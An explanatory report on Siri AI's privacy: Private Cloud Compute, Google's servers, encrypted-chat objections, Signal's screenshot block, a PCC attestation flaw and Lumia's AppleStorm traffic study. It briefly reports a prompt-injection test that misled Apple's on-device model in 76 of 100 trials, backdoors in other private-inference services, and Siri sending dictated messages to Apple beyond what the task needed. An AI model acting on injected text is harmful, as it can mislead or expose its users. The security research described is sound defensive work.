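The comparison with a search engine can still mislead. Google keeps its web index on its own computers and receives people's searches, whereas Siri AI's index of personal content is on the phone. A reader could therefore agree with the whole headline but would be wrong to conclude that Apple now has a searchable copy of their email. That claim isn't in the headline, though the "Big Brother" tag encourages that reading.

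### Whether Apple's employees can read it

If Private Cloud Compute (PCC) works as Apple describes, Apple employees cannot use Siri AI to look through anyone's mailbox. But people's questions and Siri's answers can also contain private information, and Apple has had separate rules for those.

One exception applies to people who volunteer their data. A version of Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* from before iOS 27 told users who opted in that Apple could review what they said to Siri and store Siri's responses. If Siri reads out part of an email, its response contains that part. If the same terms cover Siri AI, people who opt in would be giving Apple pieces of their private content with their consent.

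Apple also kept some data from people who had not opted in. Before iOS 27, it said it could keep transcripts of requests for up to two years, linked to a random identifier that changed several times an hour rather than to the user's account. Even so, a request such as "find the email from the fertility clinic" is revealing without the email. Apple now promises to delete requests handled by PCC once it has answered them, so the older rule would matter mainly for anything Siri still sends to Apple's ordinary servers.

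Suspicious users can also point to Apple's record. According to a Reuters report on NDTV's *Siri Data* page, Apple paid $95 million in January 2025 to settle a class action alleging that it routinely recorded and disclosed the plaintiffs' private conversations. Apple denied ever selling Siri data or using it to build marketing profiles. Later that year, CyberScoop (2025) reported that the firm Lumia Security had found that Siri sent dictated WhatsApp messages to Apple servers outside PCC even when the task did not require it.

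Some alarms about Siri have been false. In January 2025, social media users claimed that a Siri setting called "Learn from this App" sent data from people's apps to third parties. The security company Intego explained in *No, Siri's "Learn from this App" Setting Is Not Sending Data* that the setting lets Siri learn from how someone uses an app. People had confused Siri's access to an app with another company's access to its data, and they could easily make the same mistake about Siri AI.

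This history gives people a reason to want more than Apple's assurances, even though it does not show that Apple's employees read messages through Siri AI. That reason is stronger when the documentation is unclear. Before iOS 27, EFF examined the AI features on Apple's and Google's phones and could not always find out who had access to the data.

Critics also worry that Apple could loosen its rules on personal data later, after users have grown used to an assistant that can search all of it. On release day, AppleInsider described Apple's request to train its models on customers' data as a change of course, and said Apple realistically needed that data to make Siri AI work well. The change shows that Apple's policy can shift when its models need more data, though it does not show that Apple has broken its promise about personal content, because users can refuse.

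### Whether Google receives it

Months before Apple announced Siri AI, Zach Laidlaw warned in the conservative outlet The Blaze that Google could "access, save, and track any data you feed to Siri" (*Here's how to opt out of Google gobbling your iPhone data*, 2026). Laidlaw described a deal, worth an estimated $5 billion, to base the new Siri on a custom version of Google's Gemini 3. Citing "emerging reports" that Gemini needed more powerful hardware than PCC offered, Laidlaw wrote that requests in iOS 27 would run directly on Google's servers.

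Other reports at the time suggested the opposite. Techlore, a privacy site, relayed a report that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for Gemini and run the models on its own PCC servers, "walled off from Google's infrastructure". Techlore hedged this with the word "supposedly".

Neither forecast was quite right. Laidlaw was right that some requests would go to Google's machines, because Apple's most powerful server model runs in Google's data centres. But Apple processes other requests on its own hardware or on the phone, so "any data" was much too broad.

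Laidlaw also assumed that Google could read whatever its machines processed. Apple designed PCC to prevent the server's owner from doing this, though the assumption would be reasonable for an ordinary rented server. To support the claim about Google's use of data, Laidlaw quoted Google's statement in a support document that it may use personal data to train generative AI. The document covers Gemini Personal Intelligence, a Google service with its own terms, so it is poor evidence about Siri AI.

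In June, Techlicious' *Apple's Much Smarter Siri AI Is Finally Here* gave "mostly no" as its short answer to whether Google reads users' data. According to the article, Apple says it removes the user's Apple ID from the hardest requests before sending them to Google's cloud, and bars Google from training on them. Removing the ID would offer little protection by itself, because the contents of a request can still identify the user. A hotel booking, for example, may include the guest's name and address. The protection meant to stop Google from opening requests at all is more important.

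Laidlaw had anticipated this technical defence. Google has its own protected server system, Private AI Compute, and the article compared relying on it to trusting "the fox to guard the henhouse", because Google makes so much of its money from people's data. That is a fair objection if users have only Google's word to rely on. Google owns the building and the machines that handle Siri AI's requests, but this does not prove that it can read them. The user's phone also checks each server, though a serious flaw in those checks would make the objection apply to Siri AI too.

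### Objecting to a private system

In his June essay, Pritchard called Apple Intelligence probably the most privacy-friendly set of AI features available. But he considered giving AI free access to his phone "a very intimate step".

He had already tried a similar feature, Magic Cue, while reviewing Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. It finds personal information and displays it when it might be useful. During a call to his vet, it showed him the date of his dog's next appointment, which he had been meaning to ask about because he could not find the confirmation email. Although this helped him, he later turned the feature off, partly because he rarely used it but mainly because he found the way it presented information "supremely creepy".

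His distrust of Google was part of the reason. He did not want a company that makes most of its money from advertising to have unfiltered access to his personal data. But Apple's better reputation for privacy did not change his mind about Siri AI. He was most bothered by a machine finding and revealing personal information that he had not asked for.

That complaint fits some of Apple's features better than others. A user who asks Siri AI for a hotel confirmation number has chosen to start the search. Information that appears unasked during a phone call is much closer to Magic Cue, and Pritchard's article includes an Apple image of the Phone app finding useful information in calls. Someone might reasonably welcome the search and dislike the unasked help, even if both run entirely on the phone.

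The feeling can be expressed as an argument about why people share information. A person gives a vet an email address to receive appointment details, or tells a friend about an illness to get sympathy. They may not expect software to bring that information up later in an unrelated setting, perhaps while someone else is looking at the screen. This can happen even if Apple and Google cannot see the information. Pritchard does not make this argument explicitly, but it explains how someone could trust the servers and still feel they had lost privacy.

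Phones were already doing some of this, however. Apple (2025) said the device produced Siri suggestions in widgets without sending the contents of messages to Apple. Siri AI extends an existing practice, so a critic has to explain why the new version goes too far. Pritchard's reaction may also be unusual, since he wrote that he is not a fan of AI in general and uses voice commands only when driving.

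Pritchard's essay makes a stronger case for letting people refuse the feature than for withdrawing it from everyone. Cult of Mac's *How to turn off Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features* gives instructions for switching back to Siri Classic or turning Siri off completely. Pritchard solved his problem with Magic Cue in much the same way.

### What someone holding the phone could ask

Making everything searchable in one place could also do harm even if no company is involved. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, observed that to carry out tasks across apps, an assistant needs deep access to data Apple had walled off for years. Those barriers limited what software could do, but they also slowed anyone trying to piece together another person's life.

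Suppose a woman is secretly planning to leave her partner, and he picks up her unlocked phone while she is in the shower. Evidence of her plans is spread across a text about a deposit, an email from a landlord, a calendar entry for a viewing and a photo of an empty flat. To find it by hand, he would have to open several apps and guess what to search for. With Siri AI, he could type "What flats have I been looking at?" and might get an answer drawn from all four.

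Parents, employers or police officers with an unlocked phone could use the same Siri AI features that Apple advertises to the phone's owner. Total Defense's *How to Lock Down Siri and Protect Your iPhone Privacy*, a security company's general guide to Siri, warns about exposure on shared devices and locked screens. It recommends turning off "Hey Siri" to avoid accidental activation, but that would do little against someone who has the unlocked phone and can type requests to Siri.

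Defenders can reply that the partner could already read everything. An unlocked phone shows messages to anyone holding it, and iPhones had built-in search long before Siri AI. Apple also said in January 2025 that Siri could read out unread messages on request. Someone worried about a prying partner needs a passcode the partner does not know, whether or not the phone has Siri AI.

The time and effort needed to search a phone also protect its owner, so the reply does not settle the argument, though it is right that Siri AI does not unlock anything new in this situation. In ten minutes with someone else's phone, a person can ask Siri AI several questions, but few people could read ten years of email. The difference is greatest when the person prying does not know what they are looking for, since an ordinary search works best with a name or keyword.

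The harm will depend on how well Siri AI answers such questions. It can miss content in apps that have not connected to it, and a wrong answer could create unfounded suspicion. The Siri app saves conversations by default, so the prying partner might also leave a trace, though he could delete the conversation. The risk follows from how the features work, and it falls mainly on people who share a home with someone they have reason to fear. For most owners, who rarely hand over an unlocked phone, the added danger is probably small.

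In its dispute with European regulators over what access rival assistants should get, Apple itself treated broad access to a phone as dangerous, citing "clear dangers to EU users" (Apple, 2026). Apple can consistently argue that its own safeguards make Siri's access safe. But in doing so it accepts the critics' premise that an assistant with this much access is safe only if someone controls it well.

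Turning Siri AI off also protects only part of what a person has written. Pritchard can turn it off on his own phone, but it can still search the emails and texts he sends to friends if those friends use it on theirs.

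## The digital rights case: assistants that read encrypted chats

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) makes a narrower objection than Pritchard's. People who use an encrypted messaging app expect that only they and the people they write to can read the conversation. EFF argues that an assistant built into the phone undermines this expectation if it may send what it reads to a server, even a well-protected one.

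### What encryption promised

According to the cryptography blog post *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), most internet-connected devices before 2011 uploaded people's data in readable form. Hackers, lawyers with a subpoena and the platforms themselves could access it. Then Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage began to encrypt private conversations end to end by default.

Portnoy and Klosowski's September 18 post starts from the assumption behind encrypted messaging apps, that a conversation is private to the people in it. Encryption mathematically guarantees that the company running the service cannot read the messages, but that guarantee does not extend to the phones at each end. They argue that AI features in messaging apps are starting to make it less clear what stays private.

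Apple's best reply is that software on the phone has always handled decrypted messages. Notification previews, spelling checkers and search boxes all process the text, and few people consider this eavesdropping. Siri AI's index also stays on the phone. Portnoy and Klosowski largely accept this, since they call AI features "less concerning" when they run entirely on the device. They worry more about requests that need a company's server.

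### When a friend's message goes to a server

Before Siri AI, EFF examined Apple's and Google's assistants and considered sending and receiving messages separately. Composing a message with an assistant usually gives the company that runs it at least a temporary copy. The older Siri gave Apple such a copy of dictated WhatsApp messages. Apple called this expected behaviour for apps that used SiriKit, its older tool for connecting apps to Siri.

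Apple gave stronger assurances about received messages. It said the phone itself read unread messages aloud and summarized notifications, so a friend's words did not have to leave the phone for either task.

Suppose a user asks Siri AI to plan a weekend around what three friends have written in an iMessage group. If the request is hard enough to go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the model there presumably needs some of the friends' messages to answer it. Those messages were end-to-end encrypted when sent, but a computer in a data centre would then decrypt and process them.

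*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, published in Tech Policy Press, suggests a way to decide whether a chat is still end-to-end encrypted when an assistant reads it. A user who copies a chat into a chatbot may betray a friend's confidence, but the messaging system has still provided end-to-end encryption. If the app copies the chat for the user, the processing must preserve that protection, for instance by happening on the user's own device. Apple makes both iMessage and Siri AI, so it is hard for the company to treat the assistant as a third party that the user chose to involve.

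Apple can answer that PCC's protections keep the promise anyway, because the friends' messages pass through one more computer but no other person reads them. The strength of this answer depends on how far people can trust the protected hardware.

### Whether TEEs are good enough

Portnoy and Klosowski conclude in the title of their post that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict despite trusted execution environments (TEEs). The researchers in Tech Policy Press also found TEEs insufficient for strict end-to-end confidentiality. Several arguments support this conclusion, and Apple has a response to each.

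In slides for a privacy conference, Knodel contrasted encryption, which is secure in principle because breaking it would require solving an extremely hard mathematical problem, with TEEs, which are secure in principle only if their designers got the hardware right. Apple could point out that encrypted apps depend on hardware too, since a compromised phone exposes a chat however good the mathematics is. Knodel allows for this by listing a supply chain under both. But the server and the phone have different supply chains, so anyone whose messages go to the server has to rely on both.

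Critics who argue this way would accept processing on a server if homomorphic encryption, in which the server never decrypts the data, were practical for AI models. According to *AI Assistants*, an explainer on AI and encryption, homomorphic encryption gives the same confidentiality as end-to-end encryption.

A TEE also has to meet several conditions, all of them necessary. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined the system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and counted at least three: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device can obtain proof of this remotely.

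*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out before Meta launched the system. The audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta patched them all. Trail of Bits concluded that any input the hardware does not measure, or any check the developers leave out, can become a weakness.

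Apple could fairly say that these were Meta's mistakes, and that the audit shows why outsiders should be able to inspect such systems, as Apple promises for PCC. The auditing firm had also praised PCC's original design. But Meta had strong reasons to get this right and still needed outside auditors to find the flaws. The audit is therefore a reason not to treat a good design as proof that the finished system is safe, though it is not evidence that PCC has similar flaws.

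*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an ACLU article by dkg, argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially when a TEE has to keep out an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. A company that runs the servers has physical access to them and plenty of time and money. Apple has that access in its own data centres, and it also writes the iPhone software that checks whether a server is genuine. The public log and the outside observer who monitors the hardware checks would make cheating harder to hide, but most of the system still comes from Apple.

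The extension to Google's cloud weakens this objection, although it alarmed some critics. Independent vendors have to support the attestation there, so it would be harder for one company to fake a safe server, though Apple still signs the software that runs on those servers.

Signal argues that confidential computing leaves platform providers to decide which privacy guarantees they offer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*). Better hardware would not remove this objection. Apple could reply that it has published its requirements and that researchers can check whether new software still meets them. Researchers could then warn people about a bad change, but someone whose messages are on a friend's phone would have no say in whether the friend kept using Siri AI.

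Signal itself uses TEEs for contact discovery, the process that tells users which of their contacts have Signal, according to *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay defending the technology. Apple's defenders can reasonably ask why Signal would trust this hardware with users' contacts but not their messages. One possible answer is that a conversation usually reveals more than a list of phone numbers, so a failure would do more harm.

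A TEE gives a much stronger privacy guarantee than an ordinary server, but EFF is right that the guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption. While the difference hardly matters for a chat about dinner, it matters more to a journalist's source who chose an encrypted app because a government might try to read the conversation.

### The other person's phone

People who turn Siri AI off still face a privacy problem from the assistants on other people's phones. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University, writes in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that once a message arrives, the recipient's AI agent can read it, and "the sender has no way to know it".

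Suppose Leah has switched Siri AI off and texts her brother Sam about a medical diagnosis. Sam asks Siri AI to find a good week for a family visit. It searches his messages, finds Leah's hospital dates and may send that text to PCC with the request. Sam never decided to share the diagnosis, and he might not realize that the answer drew on Leah's message. Leah gets no notice and has no setting that would have prevented it.

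In a group chat, everyone's privacy depends on the least careful member. Reuter gives the example of an encrypted family group that stops being private when Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarize it. The same applies to political groups, companies and public authorities. *The Day the Provider*, an article on Meta's TEE system, describes a planned WhatsApp feature called Side Chat, which would let one person get private AI help with a conversation without disrupting it. The other members presumably would not see that anyone had asked for help.

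Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* offers a serious counterargument. It describes a tool that connected ChatGPT to Apple's messaging service as "a human trust problem" more than a technology problem. Encryption has never stopped contacts from taking screenshots of a conversation and storing them with any cloud provider.

This is true, but somebody has to choose which conversation to screenshot. Siri AI searches text messages by default, and one question can cover years of them. Sam would probably have hesitated before sending Leah's diagnosis to a company, but with Siri AI he never has to decide whether to send it.

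Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, connected the problem to smart glasses and wearable recorders. He wrote that privacy has always been "a team sport", but that these products make people depend even more on the choices of friends, colleagues and strangers. People can sometimes see that someone nearby is wearing smart glasses, but the sender of a message cannot see which assistant the recipient has turned on.

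EFF's standard is that a device's AI needs the user's opt-in before it accesses encrypted chats. This does not fully solve the problem. Apple might say that everyone in the Siri AI beta opted in, since they had to ask for it. EFF would probably answer that agreeing to use an assistant is different from agreeing to let it access encrypted chats. But even if Sam specifically agreed to that access, he would also be agreeing on Leah's behalf.

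Requiring Leah's permission too would cause other problems. Recipients have always been free to search their own letters and show them to a spouse. If every sender could veto this, Sam might not be able to search his own phone for a hospital address Leah sent him so he could visit. Running the search entirely on Sam's phone would be a better compromise, because Leah's messages would stay with the person she sent them to.

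### Encrypt It Already

In early 2026, EFF took these concerns to the companies through a campaign called Encrypt It Already. Most of its demands did not involve AI. EFF wanted Bluesky to deliver the encrypted direct messages it had promised, Telegram to encrypt direct messages by default, and Google to encrypt Android backups end to end. It also asked Apple and Google for a per-app permission that would keep AI out of secure chats.

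The permission would work like the ones that already control which apps can use a phone's location or microphone, according to CyberInsider's *Encrypt It Already campaign demands strong E2EE across popular platforms*. AppleInsider's *Encrypt It Already campaign challenges Big Tech to keep your data secure* reports that EFF wanted users to be able to deny AI access to any app, even if that meant losing some features.

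The only other request to Apple that 9to5Mac listed was to keep its promise of encrypted RCS texting between iPhones and Android phones. Apple met this request first, with iOS 26.5, which encrypts these conversations by default if the phone carrier supports it. EFF welcomed the change when it arrived. Apple met the other request in October with the Excluded Apps setting.

That is a good record for a campaign less than a year old, but the second request was milder than EFF's principle. The principle would keep the assistant out of encrypted chats until a user allowed access, whereas Excluded Apps requires the user to block it.

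EFF had also suggested an "on-device only" mode, which Samsung already offered, for people who want AI features but don't want to work out which requests go to the cloud. This mode fits the September argument better than an app-by-app block does, because Sam could keep asking about Leah's messages without any of them going to a server.

### How Signal's block works

On October 28, the day Klosowski declared victory over Excluded Apps, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that independent developers might soon be unable to offer privacy at all, according to CircleID. On November 20, she announced new protections for Signal's iPhone and Android apps, without waiting for the platforms to do more.

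On iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots inside the app. The block is meant to prevent Siri AI's on-screen awareness from reading the app's contents, since the feature has to capture the display to read it. Pogorelec tested the block by taking a screenshot in Signal and got an image of the app's logo on a white background. A new setting called Block Siri AI controls the block.

When Signal on Android detects an assistant trying to read the screen, it turns on an existing setting called Screen security, which also prevents screenshots. Signal chose this method because many Android phone makers give apps no reliable way to detect attempts to take screenshots once they have disabled them.

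Signal had used a similar defence in 2025, when it blocked Recall, a Windows 11 feature that captures the screen every few seconds and makes the captures searchable. SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’* explained that Signal set a flag that stopped Windows from capturing its chat window, so Recall recorded a blank frame. Without the block, Recall could have kept the text of messages that their senders had set to disappear.

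Shanklin (2026) reported in *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* that the protection is on by default. This partly solves Leah's problem. If she and Sam talk on Signal and both have updated the app, Siri AI cannot capture their chat from Sam's screen unless he turns the protection off. Signal warns users that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

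### What users lose

The protection blocks ordinary screenshots, which people use to save directions, settle arguments or keep evidence of threats. Users can switch it off in Signal's settings to take one, but must then remember to switch it back on.

Some people also want an assistant to read their chats. Cluley acknowledged that an assistant that looks at the screen and adds an event to a calendar can be very convenient. A Signal user who wants a friend's invitation added to their calendar now has to type in the details or turn off the block.

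The loss may be greater for disabled people. Someone who has difficulty using a touchscreen might rely on an assistant to act on a message, and a blind person might want Siri AI to describe a photo in a chat. Conventional screen readers, which read an app's text aloud, should keep working because they generally use a phone's accessibility functions and do not need screenshots. According to Reuter, Signal says AI assistants could still gain access through these functions. Blocking the functions could leave people who rely on a screen reader unable to use Signal.

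### What Signal cannot block

Blocking screenshots protects only what is on the display. Signal acknowledges that an AI agent could still reach messages through files stored on the device. Notifications are another possible route, and Signal has asked the platforms to let apps block AI access to those too. Keverenge (2026) noted in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* that screenshot blocking may not work on some Android devices.

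The gap is larger on Macs, where Signal says Apple does not provide the documented tools it would need to block screenshots reliably. Signal therefore advises people with macOS 27 to add it to Excluded Apps themselves. Many people read the same Signal conversations on a phone and a computer. If Sam does, and has not changed that setting on his Mac, Leah's messages to him are still exposed to Siri AI there.

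The update also does not affect other messaging apps. Apple's Messages is the most important of these because it comes with every iPhone and Siri AI can search it by default. Someone worried about their correspondents' assistants could move sensitive conversations to Signal only if the other people agreed.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to block AI from accessing an app's screen content, files, notifications and programming interfaces without breaking its other functions. It also wants clearer documentation. Pogorelec reported that Signal's developers had spent months trying to find out what happens to app data on iOS and Android.

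Whittaker called the current integration of AI agents an "existential threat" to privacy in apps. Her own update suggests this is too strong for now, since Signal found a way to keep Siri AI from reading its iPhone screens. But she is right that Signal depends on the companies it is trying to keep out. Its block works only while the screenshot controls can stop Apple's assistant from reading the screen, and Apple could change that in any software update.

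EFF asked for a permission that each user sets, which protects the chats on that user's phone. Signal wants the developer to be able to set it, so that one decision can cover everyone in a conversation. That is much closer to what Leah needs, but it could also let a messaging company refuse an assistant that a disabled user depends on. Signal's own update addresses this by keeping the protection on by default and letting each user turn it off, so Leah still has to trust Sam to leave it on.

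## What leaves the phone, and who can check

Apple says it does not keep the requests that Siri AI sends to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), but by default it keeps the web searches people make through Siri and some details about each request. It keeps much more from people who volunteer to help improve Siri. Outside researchers can check much of PCC's software, and in 2026 one found a serious flaw, which Apple fixed. Users can see little about where their requests went.

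### What Apple keeps

The table below is based on the notices about Siri and its improvement programme that Apple updated on October 26. People opt in to the programme by turning on either the Improve Siri and Dictation or the Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence setting.

| | Siri Classic | Siri AI | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where requests go | The phone or Apple's ordinary servers | The phone or PCC, with web searches also going to Apple | No difference |
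| Recordings of speech | Not kept | Not kept | Kept for up to two years |
| Web searches | Kept unless the user opts out | Kept unless the user opts out | Kept |
| Text of other requests, and Siri's replies | Not listed as kept | Not listed as kept | Kept for up to two years |
| Type of request, whether it worked, approximate location | Kept for up to two years | Kept for up to two years | Kept for up to two years |

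Siri Classic can search far less than Siri AI, but it sends requests the phone can't handle by itself to Apple's ordinary servers, which lack PCC's protections. Someone who returns to Siri Classic for more privacy might not notice that they lose those protections. iPhone owners in the European Union can't choose Siri AI instead, because Apple does not offer it to them.

Web searches, such as the question about the Lisbon hotel's restaurant, are the most revealing data Apple stores from people who have not volunteered. Apple uses them to improve its products, for instance by training its search models. Users can opt out by turning off Help Apple Improve Search in the phone's Search settings, but Apple still stores Siri searches from anyone who has volunteered. Its notice on searches gives no time limit for storing them.

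The October notice no longer mentions Apple keeping transcripts of ordinary requests. It mentions only searches and "usage data", such as the fact that the user sent a message. If Apple keeps nothing else, asking Siri to find an email from a fertility clinic, for example, no longer leaves a written record with Apple unless the user has volunteered to share it. But Apple introduces its list of request data with "such as", so the list may not be complete.

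If Location Services is on for Siri, the phone also sends its location with each request. Besides contacts' names and a list of apps, it may send relationships such as "my dad" and the names of alarms, reminder lists and smart-home accessories. A reminder list named after a medical treatment would be revealing even if Apple never saw the reminders in it. Apple says it uses these details only to help Siri understand people. It does not say how long it keeps the details, and it does not limit the practice to Siri Classic.

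### What volunteers give

The improvement programme is the clearest way for Apple's staff to see personal content from Siri AI. According to the main Siri notice, the data volunteers share can include their conversation history from the Siri app, which by default goes back to their first conversation. End-to-end encryption protects this history in iCloud but does not keep it from Apple if the user has agreed to share it.

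Human graders review a sample of what volunteers send. Apple says only its employees can listen to recordings, but it makes no such promise about written requests, so outside contractors might read those. Graders may also see related details, such as the names of contacts, to help them judge whether Siri answered well. Apple may keep the reviewed sample for more than two years and sets no final limit.

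Users can also connect Siri to ChatGPT, which puts some of their requests under OpenAI's rules. If they sign in with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may log those requests and any attachments and use them for training, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*.

### What Lumia Security captured in 2025

These notices are Apple's own account of what Siri sends. Yoav Magid, a researcher at Lumia Security, recorded what an earlier version actually sent and presented the work, *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He ran the tests on a Mac and passed its traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between a computer and the internet and can record the data passing between them. Siri normally refuses to send some data through a proxy because it accepts only particular security certificates, so Magid used a second tool to turn off that check.

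Saying hello to Siri produced no traffic. When he asked about the weather, Siri contacted two Apple servers, one for dictation and one for search. The data for the search server included the coordinates of the café where he was working. It also listed his weather apps, including one inside a simulated Windows computer on the Mac. The same traffic contained the title of a confidential document from Notion, a note-taking app, apparently because Siri was sending data about what audio the Mac had been playing.

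The most serious finding was that when Magid told Siri to send "Good morning" to a contact on WhatsApp, Siri sent Apple the message and the recipient's phone number. He then blocked Siri from reaching Apple's servers, and the WhatsApp message still went through, so Apple did not need the copy to complete the task. Siri also sent Apple this data after he took away its permission to learn from WhatsApp. Apple did not receive messages he sent without Siri.

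None of this went through PCC. In the study, Apple's Writing Tools, which rewrite and proofread text, sent PCC only relevant data, according to Magid's slides. AppleStorm is therefore evidence that Siri bypassed PCC, but not that PCC leaked data.

Lumia reported its findings in February 2025. Magid says that Apple acknowledged the problem in March and said it would work towards a fix, but in July attributed the behaviour to other companies' use of SiriKit. That explanation fits badly with two of his results, because Apple's own iMessage behaved the same way, as did a test app he built by following Apple's documentation. According to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025), Apple said it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and argued that its policies already disclosed these practices. Apple's Siri policy did mention location,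 but disclosure does not explain why Siri needed to send the messages.

Lumia sells software that monitors companies' AI traffic, so it benefits from public concern about hidden data flows. But Magid named his tools and described his steps in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### Whether Siri AI changed this

Under the October terms, the phone or Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles whatever a Siri AI user says or types. On paper, this fixes the main problem, because a dictated message should no longer reach Apple's ordinary servers in readable form.

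Some reasons for doubt remain. Apple still lists app names among the details that phones may send it, and Magid found Siri sending them. Apps built for older versions of Siri still work and have a separate setting, so some messages might take the old route. In the new terms, Apple promises no change for people who use Siri Classic.

A researcher could settle much of this by dictating a message to Siri AI and checking whether the device contacts the old dictation server. With Magid's list of Apple's server addresses, the researcher could easily tell the two routes apart, even without being able to read the data.

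Scientific American noted in June, three months before the new Siri's release, that no independent researchers had tested it in real-world use. In public tests since then, Engadget's tester checked which emails Siri could find, and Pogorelec checked that Signal's screenshot block worked. Those tests examined what an assistant can see on the phone, whereas Magid's method shows what it sends.

### What outsiders can inspect in PCC

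The phone encrypts PCC requests for the server, which makes their contents harder to check from outside. Apple therefore invites researchers to examine the server software.

Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to PCC before opening it to public inspection in October 2024. That month it also released source code for some of the parts that matter most for privacy. According to SecurityWeek, these include the code that checks servers' attestations, the code that enforces transparency on users' devices and the filter that keeps private data out of server logs. Apple offered $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

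Apple also pays for regular audits of how it sets up and monitors PCC servers and protects the information inside them. The latest one listed in July, *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), includes an examination by Ernst & Young for the year to April 30, 2026. This is useful evidence because an outside firm looked at Apple's procedures, not only at published code. But Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services, and the audited year ended before Apple announced that it would use Google's machines.

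### A flaw in how PCC servers start

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) failed the most informative outside test so far. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies the researcher who ran it as Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry. Selmanaj used Apple's research environment, which runs genuine PCC software on a Mac.

A PCC server installs packages of software each time it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the installing program used the file names inside a package without checking them. A specially made package could therefore use the highest level of access to put files in parts of the server where they did not belong. One safeguard that could have stopped this was an empty function in the published code, and another was optional.

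Selmanaj used the flaw to make the test server send its logs to an outside machine. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs recorded which app a request came from, how long the prompt was and how quickly the model answered. The article's examples don't include the text of any question or answer.

A second finding is more worrying for Apple's case. The server's attestation covered the approved software but not the files Selmanaj had added, which changed what the software did. An altered server could therefore look the same as a clean one. The phone checks the attestation before sending a request, so it would have accepted the altered server.

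An attacker would have needed what Apple calls "a privileged network position", according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. That probably means an insider or someone who has already broken into the data centre's network. This makes an attack less likely, but PCC has to keep these people out if it is to offer more privacy than an ordinary cloud company. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity and recorded no known exploitation.

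Apple's defenders can fairly count this as a success for outside inspection. Someone outside the company found the problem with Apple's own tools, Apple paid for the report, and the catalogue listed the fix three weeks before developers could first try Siri AI. But the flaw also shows that people may not quickly notice a missing check in published code. Ahmed's conclusion that Apple cannot read people's texts is therefore too strong if it rests on the design alone.

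### The Google servers

Outsiders have had less time to examine the part of PCC that runs in Google's data centres. In June, Google Cloud (2026) said the new platform met Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency, although Apple was still adding protections that summer.

Apple planned to explain the technical details at a conference in June, and had promised a security guide and research programme for later in the year. In mid-September, just after Siri AI's release, the newest post about PCC on Apple's security research blog was still the June announcement. Apple had therefore not yet announced the research programme there, although PCC servers were already handling the hardest Siri AI requests.

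### Attacks on other protected servers

Other companies also sell AI services that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), as PCC does on Google's machines. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several failures at these companies in November, none of which involved Apple.

The first breach came to light when the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use those secrets. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in trusted execution environments (TEEs). The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

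At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected area even though the hardware worked as it should. The company had left an administrative function in its model-serving software without a password, and a second bug exposed it to outside requests. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but did not see how an attacker could exploit it.

A third service, Venice, advertised end-to-end encryption but sent the key for encrypting its answers outside the encrypted part of the request. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have swapped in a different key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this since March.

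PCC has had more scrutiny than these services. According to Miller, their software had received only one professional audit, and he knew of no bug bounty for it. Apple has paid for repeated audits and offers large bug bounties. Its phones also will not send requests to servers running software that Apple has not approved, so a server left in developer mode should be rejected.

Approved software can still contain mistakes, as it did at NEAR AI. Miller advises reviewers to look for anything the server's operator can change without the change appearing in the attestation. Selmanaj found that kind of gap in PCC.

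Other attacks, such as side-channel attacks, target the TEE hardware itself. They matter for PCC because its Google servers depend on the same kind of Intel and NVIDIA hardware as these services. Researchers will be able to test Apple's defences against these attacks better once Apple gives them the access to live servers it promised in June.

Secure servers do not stop hostile text from misleading the AI model. According to Fox News, researchers at RSAC misled Apple's earlier on-device model this way in 76 of 100 tests, before Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4.

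### What users can see

Siri AI does not show on screen whether it answered a request on the phone or in PCC. The phone's Siri settings show whether the phone processes speech itself without sending it to Apple, but not what happened to an individual request, such as the one about the Lisbon hotel.

To check what left the phone, the user needs the log of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) requests, which Apple now calls the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report (originally the Apple Intelligence Report). According to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1*, users of the original version chose to record the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, then exported a file that any text editor could open. If the current version keeps those limits, nobody can use it to check a request more than seven days old.

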